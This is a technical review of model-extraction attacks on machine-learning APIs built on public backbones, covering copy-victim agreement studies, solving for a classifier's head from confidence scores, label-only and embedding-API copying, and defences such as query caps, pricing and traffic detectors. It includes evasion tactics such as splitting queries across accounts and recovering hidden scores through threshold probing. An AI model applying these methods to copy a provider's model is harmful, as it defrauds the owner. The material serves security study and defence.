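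The simplest way to hold the victim's accuracy fixed is to attack the same victim with two copiers. Raj and Varma in effect did this by attacking each linear-probed victim with both a ViT-L/16 copier and a copier that used the victim's backbone.

On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/16 copy agreed with the ResNet-18 victim slightly more often than the ResNet-18 copy did. But the ResNet-18 copy was 67.02% accurate, and at that accuracy it would be expected to agree with the victim about 54.8% of the time. It actually agreed 69.42% of the time. Its adjusted agreement was 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the ViT-L/16 copy.

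The same thing happened with the other CIFAR-10 victims that allow a comparison, the three larger ResNets and ViT-S/16. A copier with the victim's own backbone had higher adjusted agreement in all five CIFAR-10 cases and all six Indoor-67 cases. On Caltech-256 it did so in only three of six cases, and some of the ResNet copies on that dataset had learned so little that they were right less than 20% of the time.

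The copier's backbone seems to have two effects. A strong backbone makes the copy more accurate, which raises its agreement with any accurate victim. If the copier and victim share a backbone, the copy repeats more of the victim's peculiarities, even when it is worse at the task. The first effect helps someone who wants to sell a cheaper bird classifier, and the second helps a fraudster who tests schemes on a copy of a bank's fraud detector.

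The second effect may not depend on the victim's answers. Two heads trained on the same features will misclassify many of the same images, even if both learned only from true labels. Raj and Varma didn't train a head on true labels alone for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of copying from the similarity that comes from shared features.

Their three ViT-B/16 victims allow another test, because they share an architecture and differ much less in accuracy than the ResNets and transformers do. The table adds the copies' accuracy and the adjusted agreement to the results described earlier. Each copy had the same backbone as its victim.

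| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Indoor-67: copy's accuracy (%) | Indoor-67: adjusted agreement | Caltech-256: copy's accuracy (%) | Caltech-256: adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 49.70 | 0.17 | 63.23 | 0.13 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1K | 52.84 | 0.27 | 59.78 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 63.58 | 0.35 | 68.30 | 0.23 |

The order is the same on both tasks. The clearest comparison is on Caltech-256, where the DINO and ImageNet-21K victims were almost equally accurate. The DINO copy was over three points less accurate than the ImageNet-21K copy, yet it agreed with its victim about one point more often. The kind of pretraining therefore seems to affect how closely a copy follows its victim, beyond its effect on accuracy. However, a one-point difference in raw agreement would matter little to an owner.

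DINO's higher unadjusted agreement than the ResNets on Indoor-67 is no more than accuracy predicts. The DINO victim was at least 22 points more accurate than any ResNet victim, and its adjusted agreement of 0.27 is below that of all four ResNets, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.36.

### What happens when the copier has a different backbone

The large losses in StolenLoRA, where a copier lacked the victim's backbone, seem to favour shared pretraining. Wang and colleagues measure success as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. By that measure, the two versions of their attack scored 83% to 97% with the victim's backbone and 47% to 76% with another. (The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from a copier with the victim's own backbone. The best result with a different one was 76.09%.)

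The attack may depend less on the backbone than Knockoff Nets does because of how it handles labels. The copier keeps a generated picture's intended label without querying the victim only if the rough copy predicts the same class with at least 95% confidence. As training goes on, it replaces each label q with μq + (1 − μ)p, where p is the copy's own prediction and μ sets how slowly the label changes. This softens labels that don't fit the picture, which are a greater danger when the copier's features differ from the victim's.

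Good queries mattered more when the copy and the victim had different backbones. Wang and colleagues tried the simpler version of the attack without the language model that writes the picture descriptions. On indoor scenes, the copy lost 7.7 points of accuracy when it used the victim's backbone and 12.1 when it used the other one. A copier who already has suitable features can apparently manage with less varied examples.

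These results don't prove that shared pretraining helped, because the replacement backbone was pretrained differently and may have been worse for these tasks. The pretraining method can greatly affect a LoRA classifier's accuracy. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) compared 32 vision backbones on detecting attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph. A CLIP backbone with 90 million parameters had an average error rate of 0.3%, while a 600-million-parameter backbone from a multimodal language model averaged 5.0%.

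The missing control is to fine-tune the replacement backbone on the true labels and measure its accuracy. If it reached only 60% on the birds, a copy with 50% accuracy would be a good result for that backbone. If it reached 88%, like the victim, the difference between the backbones would explain the copy's low accuracy.

Wang and colleagues came close to running this control. They trained a copy with the replacement backbone on the victim's own training images and compared its scores with the victim's. The scores differed less on test images of birds and scenes than on general web images. They conclude that a LoRA copy can match its victim on the task without matching it elsewhere, and attribute the remaining difference to the backbones. But most pairs of classifiers diverge more on unfamiliar inputs, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for a copy with the victim's own backbone.

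An experiment with spiking networks, whose units pass on brief pulses over several time steps, suggests that a difference in internals between a copy and its victim need not matter much on ordinary inputs. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) copied both conventional and spiking networks, using copies with the same design as the conventional victims. On two sets of simple images, handwritten digits and clothing, the two kinds of victim were within about two points of each other in accuracy. Across four attacks and three datasets, the copy's agreement with its victim on test images was more than two points lower for the spiking victim in only two of the 12 cases, and it was higher in six.

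On random noise, copies agreed with the spiking victims 38% less often than with the conventional ones. Most of this gap arose because spiking networks turn an image into pulses at random, so the same input can get different answers. Once Moshruba and Parsa accounted for this inconsistency, the gap was 8%. All the networks were trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of shared pretraining, but it does suggest that a copier can often match a differently built victim on the inputs customers care about.

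Reusing the victim's exact features can even lower a copy's accuracy. The copy of the *Gecko* classifier that reached 85.71% accuracy started from the victim's backbone and trained every layer. Freezing the backbone lowered its accuracy to 83.38%. Freezing the complete public encoder lowered it to 55.81%, even though that encoder produced exactly the features the secret predictor received, probably because 6,400 examples are too few to train a simple predictor on roughly 100,000 numbers per image.

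Pretraining helps a copier even when the victim lacks it. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025), a pretrained ResNet copy of a CIFAR-10 victim was more accurate at every query budget than the original copy trained from scratch, and it agreed with the victim more often. Like Raj and Varma's results, this suggests that good features help a copier more than shared features do.

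Research on language models has not settled how much a shared starting point matters either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model can pick up unrelated traits from another model's outputs without sharing its starting weights or architecture, while *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports no such transfer between different base models.

### Victims with equal accuracy

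The most direct test would compare victims that have the same accuracy but different backbones. Raj and Varma didn't set out to build such victims, but their linear-probed and fully fine-tuned results together include six pairs of a ResNet and a transformer with accuracies within a quarter of a point of each other. The table lists these pairs, along with the closest pair on Caltech-256, which differs by one point. The copier was always a linear-probed ViT-L/16. "Full" means full fine-tuning, "head" means linear probing, and the figures are percentages.

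| Task | ResNet victim | Accuracy | Agreement | Transformer victim | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, full | 97.41 | 93.96 | ViT-L/16, head | 97.61 | 94.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, full | 97.62 | 93.80 | ViT-L/16, head | 97.61 | 94.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, full | 98.42 | 93.10 | ViT-S/16, full | 98.33 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, full | 98.42 | 93.10 | ViT-B/16, full | 98.33 | 91.06 |
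| Indoor-67 | ResNet-34, full | 78.73 | 41.42 | ViT-S/16, head | 78.51 | 49.70 |
| Indoor-67 | ResNet-101, full | 82.61 | 49.48 | ViT-B/16, head | 82.76 | 46.79 |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-101, full | 88.70 | 61.67 | ViT-B/16, head | 87.67 | 54.72 |

In the second pair, the ViT-L/16 victim used the same frozen backbone as its copier, while the ResNet-50 victim had a different architecture and different pretraining, and all its layers had been changed from the published weights. Their accuracies differed by a hundredth of a point and their agreement by only half a point. If shared pretraining by itself made a classifier much easier to copy, agreement should have differed more here.

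The transformer was easier to copy in four of the seven pairs, and the ResNet in three. Three of the transformer's four leads were under one point. In the fourth, the first Indoor-67 pair, the transformer's agreement was eight points higher, but on Caltech-256 the ResNet's was almost seven points higher. With accuracy held equal, there is no consistent sign that the foundation model is easier to copy.

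However, CIFAR-10 is too easy to show which explanation is right. The copy of the fully fine-tuned ResNet-101 was 93.80% accurate and the victim 98.42%, so these accuracies alone limited their agreement to between 92.2% and 95.4%. Agreement can vary more on the harder tasks, but the owners of the two victims trained them differently for those tasks. Full fine-tuning adapts a backbone to the task, which may have made the ResNets' answers easier for a good copier to learn.

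Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already matched accuracy on purpose in *Last One Standing*. They used three methods to adapt language models to classify text: LoRA, soft prompts (trained numbers added to the model's input) and in-context learning (putting a few labelled examples in the prompt). They adjusted the training so that all three reached comparable accuracy, then copied each victim by applying LoRA to the same base model. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, 1,000 queries were enough for over 80% agreement between copy and victim at each of three base model sizes. Queries written by GPT-3.5 worked nearly as well as real ones.

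Wen and colleagues tested whether the method of adaptation matters and found all three methods vulnerable to copying. But they gave the copier the victim's base model every time, so the experiment can't show how much having the same base model helped. *Gecko*'s comparison of two classifiers on one backbone has the same limitation.

The rest of the literature doesn't fill the gap. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers and found that few could be compared with one another. Earlier descriptions of what an attacker knows had also overlooked pretrained models.

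To separate the two causes, a researcher would need a task hard enough that models often disagree, such as classifying indoor scenes or bird species. The researcher would build victims by adapting several public backbones with the same method, using fewer training examples for the stronger backbones so that every victim had the same accuracy, say 80%. Copiers built on each backbone would then query every victim with the same photographs and receive only top-1 labels. Each copier would also have a control, built on the same backbone but trained on true labels, to measure how often two models agree when neither has learned from the other.

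Each pairing would need several copies, because a single copy doesn't show how much predictions can vary between similar copies. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tested thousands of slightly altered versions of one stolen income classifier. Even when the alterations were small, each version disagreed with the original copy on at most about 10% of people, but at least 20% of people had their prediction changed in at least one version.

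If accuracy explains Raj and Varma's result, a given copier would agree about equally often with every victim, whatever the victim's backbone. If shared pretraining explains it, agreement would be highest, and furthest above the control, when victim and copier had the same backbone. If the quality of the copier's features explains it, the best backbone would produce the best copies of every victim, including victims built on other backbones.

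## What hiding confidence scores changes

Raj and Varma gave their copiers only top-1 labels. An API that also returns confidence scores reveals more, and for a linear-probed classifier the scores can reveal everything the owner trained.

### Solving for the head

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked text classifiers built on BERT, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They assumed the copier knew which version of BERT the owner had used.

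Their attack solves the linear equations described earlier. In each equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the input's features and the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, because softmax divides by the same sum for every class and that sum cancels in the ratio.

With n features, n + 1 queries therefore give enough equations for every class. The copier can set the first class's weights and bias to zero and use the differences from that class as the weights and biases of the others. The resulting head returns the same probabilities as the victim's.

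Earlier attacks of this kind required the copier to choose the numbers that enter the layer, for example by changing one feature at a time. Against BERT, that would mean finding a sentence that produces a given list of 768 features. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proved that knowing the features is enough, because randomly drawn feature vectors are almost certain to give independent equations. Because computers round numbers, the copier sends some extra queries and looks for the weights that best fit all the answers. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

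They tested it on SST-2, where the task is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and on MNLI, which has three classes. BERT-base has 768 features and BERT-small has 512. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Backbone | Accuracy, backbone frozen | Agreement, backbone frozen | Accuracy, fully fine-tuned | Agreement, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 75 | 100 | 91 | 83 |
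| SST-2 | BERT-small | 70 | 100 | 87 | 79 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 43 | 100 | 83 | 44 |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 45 | 100 | 77 | 44 |

When the owner had trained only the head, the copier needed between 513 and 1,536 queries to make a copy that matched the victim on every test input. When the owner had trained the whole network, the public BERT gave the copier only approximate features, and agreement fell as the owner trained the backbone at a higher learning rate. At the highest rate, the MNLI copies agreed with their victims on 44% of inputs, not far above the 33% that guessing would give.

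Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first trained a copy on the victim's scores in the ordinary way, to get closer to its fine-tuned backbone, and then solved for the head on top of that copy. With 6,734 to 39,270 queries, solving for the head added at most four points of agreement with the victim.

The attack worked perfectly only on classifiers too inaccurate to have much commercial value, such as one that was right 43% of the time on a three-class task. An owner building on BERT therefore had good reason to fine-tune it, which also made the attack less effective. Stronger backbones can be accurate without fine-tuning. Raj and Varma's ViT-L/16 classifier was 97.61% accurate on CIFAR-10 with its backbone frozen. An owner can now sell a very accurate classifier whose only secret is its head, which full scores would expose. This is a stronger form of the trade-off than the one Raj and Varma measured,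 but the owner can avoid it by withholding the scores, which doesn't reduce accuracy.

Full scores also let a copier check a guess about the backbone. After solving for a ViT-L/16 head with 1,025 answers, the copier can predict scores for another hundred images. If the guess is right, the predictions match the API's scores almost exactly.

Researchers later extracted the projection matrix of commercial OpenAI language models, according to the review *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023). This matrix is the layer that turns a model's features into a score for each possible next token, much as a classifier's head turns features into a score for each class. The models' other layers stayed secret.

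### How much less a label reveals

Hiding confidence scores makes Raj and Varma's indoor-scene classifier harder to copy. Its head uses 1,024 features to sort images into 67 classes. If the copier sets one class's parameters to zero, 66 × 1,025 = 67,650 free parameters remain. Each answer that includes all the scores gives 66 equations, so 1,025 answers are enough in principle to determine every parameter.

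A top-1 label is one of 67 possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 67, or about 6.07, bits. Learning each parameter to 8 bits, meaning which of 256 possible values it has, takes 541,200 bits in total, so the copier would need at least about 89,000 labels. At Amazon's rate for ordinary image recognition, the labels would cost $89 and the full-score answers about $1.

The real number of labels needed is higher, because a label carries 6.07 bits only if all 67 classes seem equally likely beforehand. A copier who expects "bakery" and gets "bakery" learns almost nothing. Labels also never reveal the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and bias in the head makes the confidence scores more extreme but leaves every label the same.

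One way to recover a head from labels is to search for the boundaries between classes. The copier blends a photograph that the victim labels "bakery" with one that it labels "library". The label switches at some mixture, and the copier can find that point to within 1/256 in eight queries by halving the range each time. The two classes have nearly equal scores at that point, and the copier can compute the blend's features, which gives one equation for the weights. Finding all the weights, except for their scale, would take 67,649 such equations, or about 541,000 queries. A precise answer would take more queries, because small errors would build up in a system this large.

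Recovering a network from labels alone is much harder when it has several secret layers. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first practical way to use only labels to recover a network that behaves the same as the original. The attack works only on networks with a single output, and it needs so many queries and so much computing that it suits only small ones.

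### Why a useful copy needs fewer labels

Raj and Varma sent each victim 5,000 queries, far too few to determine its head. The table compares that number with the minimum needed for their three ViT-L/16 victims, where the copier used the same backbone.

| Task | Free parameters in the head | Minimum labels, at 8 bits per parameter | Agreement after 5,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,225 | 22,000 | 94.28 |
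| Indoor-67 | 67,650 | 89,000 | 60.52 |
| Caltech-256 | 261,375 | 261,000 | 62.94 |

For the indoor scenes, 5,000 labels carry less than 6% of the bits needed to determine the head, yet the copy agreed with the victim on three in five photographs, compared with one in 67 for random guessing.

The copy can do this because it only has to match the victim's answers, not its weights. Suppose a classifier calls any bird below 5 on some feature a sparrow and any bird above 5 a finch, and birds are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Seven well-chosen queries locate the cutoff to within 0.08, so the two models disagree on at most 0.8% of birds. Seven more would cut that to about 0.006%, but no customer would notice the improvement. The early queries matter most, and a copier can stop once the remaining errors are rare. Many of a real head's parameters also matter little, because they multiply features that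 hardly vary among the photographs customers send.

Hiding the scores still made the indoor-scene classifier much harder to copy. A copier who knew the backbone and saw precise scores could in principle have reached 100% agreement with it using about a fifth as many queries.

### What copiers lose in practice

Most copiers don't know the victim's exact features, so they can't solve for its head. Instead, they train a copy on the victim's answers, and studies disagree about how much confidence scores help. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports that attacks with full scores perform far better than attacks with labels alone. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found that the difference was often less than 1%.

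Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. Orekondy and colleagues copied six image classifiers with up to 50,000 queries each, once with all the scores and once with labels only. Without the scores, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 0.2% in accuracy, while the copy of the classifier for 200 bird species lost 23.4%. Shafran and colleagues similarly found that scores hardly helped a copier with plenty of suitable data on CIFAR-10 and MNLI. In Chen and colleagues' tests, though, a CIFAR-10 copy lost 3.6 points without scores, so the loss isn't always negligible even on that task.

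The choice of queries probably also matters. When a classifier assigns a 99% probability to a picture showing a house sparrow, the label alone gives nearly all the information in the scores. But Orekondy and colleagues queried the bird classifier with general ImageNet photographs. For a photograph of a truck, the classifier might give several species around 5% each, and the top label then depends on a tiny difference between them. The full scores still show which species the truck resembles more and which less.

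If this is right, a copier with realistic pictures should lose less accuracy when scores are hidden, and the results for StolenLoRA are consistent with that. Wang and colleagues sent generated pictures of birds to a classifier for the same 200 species. With a copy built on the victim's backbone, the simpler version of their attack reached 75.35% accuracy from scores and 67.00% from labels alone. That loss was about a third of the one in the older experiment, but the backbones and query budgets also differed, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

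When the copier used a different backbone from the owner's, labels sometimes worked better than scores. The accuracy of the Caltech-256 copy rose from 51.75% to 56.69% when Wang and colleagues removed the scores. They suggest that the scores led the copy to fit the generated pictures too closely. Hiding scores may therefore do nothing to stop a copier who has a different backbone. The result doesn't mean that publishing scores would be safer, because a copier can always discard them.

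Copying from labels also works on text. Wen and colleagues copied adapted language models using only the labels, though the attacker knew the victim's base model.

Researchers have also developed ways to make up for missing scores. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack that erases parts of an image to remove the victim model's first choice and reveal the classes ranked below it. The attacker also runs the partly trained copy on several versions of each image with random patches missing, averages the copy's scores, and trains the next copy on those averages and the victim's labels. The averages reduce overfitting, a common problem when a model learns from labels alone.

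Hiding scores also makes data-free attacks harder, because they use small changes in the victim's scores to improve the generator that makes their queries. A label usually stays the same when an image changes slightly, so it gives no signal for improving the generator. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, used changes in the copy's scores instead. They also trained the generator with public images, which could be unrelated to the task, so that its queries would roughly resemble real pictures. Their method worked on a task with 100 classes.

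### Short lists and rounded scores

An owner can also return something between a bare label and the full scores, such as the top three classes with precise scores. Each answer then gives a copier who knows the features two equations, since each equation compares two of the listed classes. Copying the 67-class head therefore takes at least 67,650 / 2 = 33,825 answers, compared with 1,025 for full scores. At $0.001 each, those answers still cost only $34. The copier also has to find images that bring every class into the top three.

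Rounding works differently because it removes the small scores first. If the classifier is 97% sure that a photograph shows a bakery, the other 66 classes share the remaining 3%, an average of about 0.05% each. Rounding to whole percentages turns most of these scores into zeros, so the copier loses the equations for those classes. A score that rounds to 1% may be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range. By contrast, if two classes round to 40% and 35%, the copier knows the logarithm of their ratio to within about 0.03. Rounding therefore protects confident answers much better than doubtful ones, and a copier can look for images that produce doubtful answers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected rounding to hinder their attack but didn't test it.

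The top-1 experiments give a rough limit on how much shortening or rounding answers can hinder copiers who train on them. A copier can always reduce a longer answer to its top label, so showing more should never leave the copier worse off. Orekondy and colleagues used the label-only API as the extreme case for this reason. On CIFAR-10, removing every score lowered their copy's accuracy by 0.2%, so a top-three list or rounded scores could hardly do more. On the birds, removing every score lowered it by 23.4%, the most an owner could hope for from either method. They concluded that truncating answers only delays copying slightly, by making the attacker send more queries.

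Some APIs let the caller set a confidence threshold and return a class only if its score meets that threshold. Even if the API doesn't return the scores, a copier can recover them by sending the same image with different thresholds. Starting at 50%, then trying 25% or 75% depending on the result, and halving the range each time, the copier can locate a score to within one percentage point in seven queries. An owner who wants to offer thresholds without revealing scores has to stop callers from changing the threshold with every query.

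### APIs that return embeddings

Some companies sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of labels. To find documents by meaning, a search system stores an embedding for each document and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the user's question. The embedding is the product, so the owner can't replace it with a label.

An embedding also reveals more than a classifier's answer does. At 8 bits per number, an embedding with 1,024 numbers holds 8,192 bits. The 66 independent scores from the indoor-scene classifier hold 528 bits, and its label holds at most 6.07. The embedding is the backbone's direct output, and a classifier's head discards most of that detail in producing its scores or label.

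Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied commercial embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere. They trained their own models on texts paired with the embeddings the APIs returned. The copies cost less than $300 and retrieved documents as effectively as the originals. They also trained a single model on the outputs of several providers, and made copies with shorter embeddings that still performed competitively. Xu and colleagues' cheap copies of GraphCLIP relied on the same kind of access.

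Full fine-tuning normally protects a classifier's head from an algebraic attack, because an outsider can't compute the final features. The owner removes this protection by offering those features as embeddings from the same network through a second API. With full scores, a copier can solve for the head by sending about 1,025 inputs to both APIs, without knowing the backbone. The copier can then train a network to produce the features, as Tamber and colleagues did.

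### What honest customers lose

Hiding confidence scores doesn't change a classifier's accuracy, but, like distorting the scores, it harms customers who use them. Orekondy and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the original probabilities and an answer that puts 100% on the top class. The sum was typically 1, give or take 0.5. If the top class has probability p, the sum is 2(1 − p), so a value of 1 means that the API presents a 50% chance as a certainty.

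Without scores, customers can't set their own thresholds. A hospital screening for cancer may want to recall every patient with more than a 20% chance of disease, because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. An API that returns only labels applies the same rule for every customer, usually choosing the most likely class. Customers also can't rank the results. A wildlife charity that has time to examine only a hundred photographs would want the ones most likely to show a rare species, but a label-only API might return a thousand photographs marked with that species in no useful order.

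Without confidence scores, customers no longer know which answers to distrust, which is perhaps the most serious loss. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs with 90% accuracy, so 1,000 labels are wrong. On 8,000 of the photographs it is highly confident and right 98% of the time, which leaves 160 errors. On the other 2,000 it is unsure and right 58% of the time, which leaves 840. A customer who sees the scores can check the 2,000 doubtful photographs by hand and correct 840 errors, while one who sees only labels and checks 2,000 photographs at random would find about 200.

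This assumes that the scores are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Black-Box Dissector* notes that models trained on bare labels tend to be poorly calibrated, so a rival who copies a label-only API may also have trouble offering reliable scores, though a few hundred hand-labelled examples could help correct them.

An owner could restore much of the lost value by marking doubtful labels, using a threshold that callers can't change. In the example above, the mark would pick out the same 2,000 photographs. It adds at most one bit to each answer, which lowers the minimum for the 67-class head from about 89,000 answers to about 77,000. The marks might help a copier more than this drop indicates, because they could be used to find images near the class boundaries. They wouldn't help a customer who needs a ranking or a different threshold.

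## What query limits and monitoring change

An API that returns only labels still gives a copier one training example per query. The owner can limit how many answers each customer gets, charge more for them, or watch the traffic for signs of copying. None of these measures makes the classifier less accurate, so any that worked would avoid the trade-off that Raj and Varma describe. But copying a classifier built on a public backbone takes few queries, and a copier can look like a small customer.

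### Caps and prices

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists the query budgets of published attacks. On CIFAR-10, attackers with suitable images used fewer than 10,000 queries, attackers with unrelated photographs used between 1,000 and 50,000, and a data-free attack used 20 million. Raj and Varma's budgets ranged from 2,000 to 20,000. The table shows how long one account would take to send different numbers of queries under three daily caps.

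| Daily cap per account | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 50 days | 200 days | 548 years |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 5 days | 20 days | 55 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 5.5 years |

All three caps rule out the data-free attack from a single account. None of them stops an attack of 5,000 queries, and only the lowest delays it by more than a week.

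Honest customers' needs limit how low a daily query cap can go. A wildlife camera that takes one photograph a minute produces 1,440 a day, so a cap of 1,000 would block almost a third of them. Any cap that lets this customer work normally also lets someone copying the classifier finish 5,000 queries within four days.

To stop the attack outright, the owner would have to limit the total number of answers an account can ever receive. A limit of 1,000 would cut off the camera after 17 hours. The copier could still open four more accounts, or settle for 1,000 answers, which produced over 80% agreement in one of Wen and colleagues' tests.

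Delaying a copier helps the owner somewhat if the classifier changes in the meantime. If the owner retrains it every month, a copier who needs 50 days will collect answers from two versions. But two accurate versions agree on most inputs, so most of the older answers remain good training examples.

Raising the price per query hurts large customers far more than copiers. At Amazon's rate of $0.001 per image, the 5,000-query attack costs $5 and the camera's owner pays $1.44 a day. To make the attack cost $1,000, the classifier's owner would have to charge $0.20 per image, and the camera's owner would then pay $288 a day. A surcharge on heavy users wouldn't help either, because 5,000 queries is light use.

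A fixed fee works better. If every account costs $1,000 to open, a customer who sends millions of images hardly notices, but the copier's bill rises from $5 to $1,005. Crowd workers would label 5,000 ordinary photographs for a third of that, so the copier would save nothing on a task they can do. The fee also makes a daily cap more effective. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, a copier with one account needs 50 days, and finishing in one day would take 50 accounts, which cost $50,000. But the fee also deters small customers and anyone who wants to try the service first.

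### How many answers are enough

Learning theory relates the number of answers a copier receives to the quality of the copy. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes models that run on users' own computers but need the owner's permission for each input, and it includes one such result. The result concerns only pairs of inputs and answers, so it also applies to an API.

Suppose the copier searches a family of functions for the one that best fits N answers, and the victim belongs to that family. The queries are independent draws from the distribution on which the copy will be tested, and each answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class. There is then a constant C such that, if

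N ≥ C·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

the copy's average squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The quantity d is the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which one can set a threshold for each input and still find, for every possible pattern of "above" and "below", a function in the family that produces it.

For weighted sums of 1,024 features plus an offset, d is 1,025. For a deep network, d can be as large as the number of weights or larger, and ViT-L/16 has about 303 million weights. d can therefore be roughly 300,000 times smaller for a copier who already has the backbone and learns only a head than for one who has to learn the whole network. This formalizes the point that a small head on a public backbone needs few queries.

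An owner can't use the formula to choose a safe cap, because it gives a number of answers that is enough for a good copy, and far fewer may also be enough. One reason is that d doesn't depend on how well the backbone separates the classes. Suppose the features of every input lie within R of some central point and at least γ from the boundary between two classes. A classical result then replaces 1,025 with about (R/γ)² + 1, whenever that is smaller. If R is 10 and γ is 1, this gives 101.

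If Raj and Varma are right that stronger backbones leave wider gaps between classes, γ is larger for the most accurate classifiers. The owner of a better classifier would then need a lower query cap to get the same protection.

The guarantee no longer holds if the victim model lies outside the family of models the copier can train, as it usually does when the owner has fine-tuned every layer or started from a different backbone. More answers then improve the copy only up to the best imitation the copier's features allow. A query cap can keep the copy from reaching that limit.

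### Detecting copiers by their queries

A single query rarely identifies a copier. A photograph of a truck sent to a bird classifier might come from a copier, or from a roadside camera set up to watch for birds. Detectors therefore analyze many queries together. Suppose a copier's queries differ from customers' by an average of 0.2 standard deviations on some feature. That difference is almost impossible to detect from one query, but the average of 400 queries has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the difference is four standard errors.

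*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies this idea to text queries sent to language-model APIs. The detector turns each query into an embedding with a small public model and groups the embeddings into windows of 1,500. It compares each window with past traffic that the owner believes to be honest, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity between queries within the new window, plus the average similarity within the past traffic, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

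If the average similarity is 0.4 within each set and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, and the two sets look alike. If a copier's queries are all on one subject, the average similarity might be 0.6 within the window and only 0.3 between the window and past traffic, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

The owner sets the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of honest batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so 5% of these comparisons exceeded it. In use, only 0.3% of honest windows raised an alarm, probably because the detector compares each new window with 20 batches of past traffic and averages the results, which reduces noise.

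The evaluation covered 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, and compared the detector with six others adapted for the purpose. The table includes two of those six. One uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic, relative to its spread. The other is PRADA, an older detector that checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution. The figures are percentages of windows that raised an alarm.

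| Detector | Honest windows | 5% copier's queries | 10% copier's queries | 25% copier's queries | All copier's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The MMD detector is the most useful of the three because it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers, ten of them copiers, each send one window of queries. The MMD detector would flag all ten copiers and about 30 honest customers, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. PRADA would flag about eight copiers and about 730 honest customers.

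False alarms also accumulate for large customers. A charity that sends a million photographs fills 667 windows and, at a rate of 0.3%, could expect two false alarms. This hardly matters if an alarm leads to a phone call, but if it closes the account or changes the answers, the owner may lose one of its best customers.

The perfect score for pure attack traffic partly reflects which attacks were tested, since several sent text derived from Wikipedia while the honest traffic included film reviews and news stories. Liu and colleagues found the attacks hardest to detect at low concentrations when the copier's queries were close in meaning to the honest ones.

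A 5,000-query attack would fill its first window after 1,500 queries. By then the copier has 30% of the planned answers and can keep them even if the owner closes the account. A copier with four accounts could send 1,250 queries from each and never fill a window. The owner could pool the traffic of many accounts, but then the copier's queries might be too diluted to notice. If the copier sends 100 of the 10,000 queries an API answers in a day, its share is 1%, well below the lowest share in the test. An alarm on pooled traffic also doesn't identify the account responsible.

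### Detection with random labels

*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects suspicious accounts querying an image classifier and changes the answers they receive. The owner first records the mean and covariance (how the features vary together) of the training images' features in each class. For each account, the system keeps a sliding window of the latest queries' features and predicted classes. It groups these queries by predicted class and measures how far each group's mean and covariance are from those of the training images. A weighted sum of these distances over the classes gives the account's score, and the system returns random labels to accounts with suspicious scores.

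For example, a bird classifier might label some of a copier's truck photographs as sparrows. The features of those photographs would differ on average from those of real sparrow photographs, even if a few trucks resembled sparrows. Honest customers' photographs can also differ from the training images, perhaps because they were taken at night, so the system adjusts for such overall shifts before it computes the score.

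Unlike most of the answer-altering methods described earlier, D-ADD works when the API returns only labels. It needs no examples of attacks and no retraining of the classifier. Mei and colleagues report strong protection against several types of attack with little effect on honest users. But a customer whom the detector wrongly flags pays for random labels, which are right only once in 200 times when the classifier covers 200 bird species.

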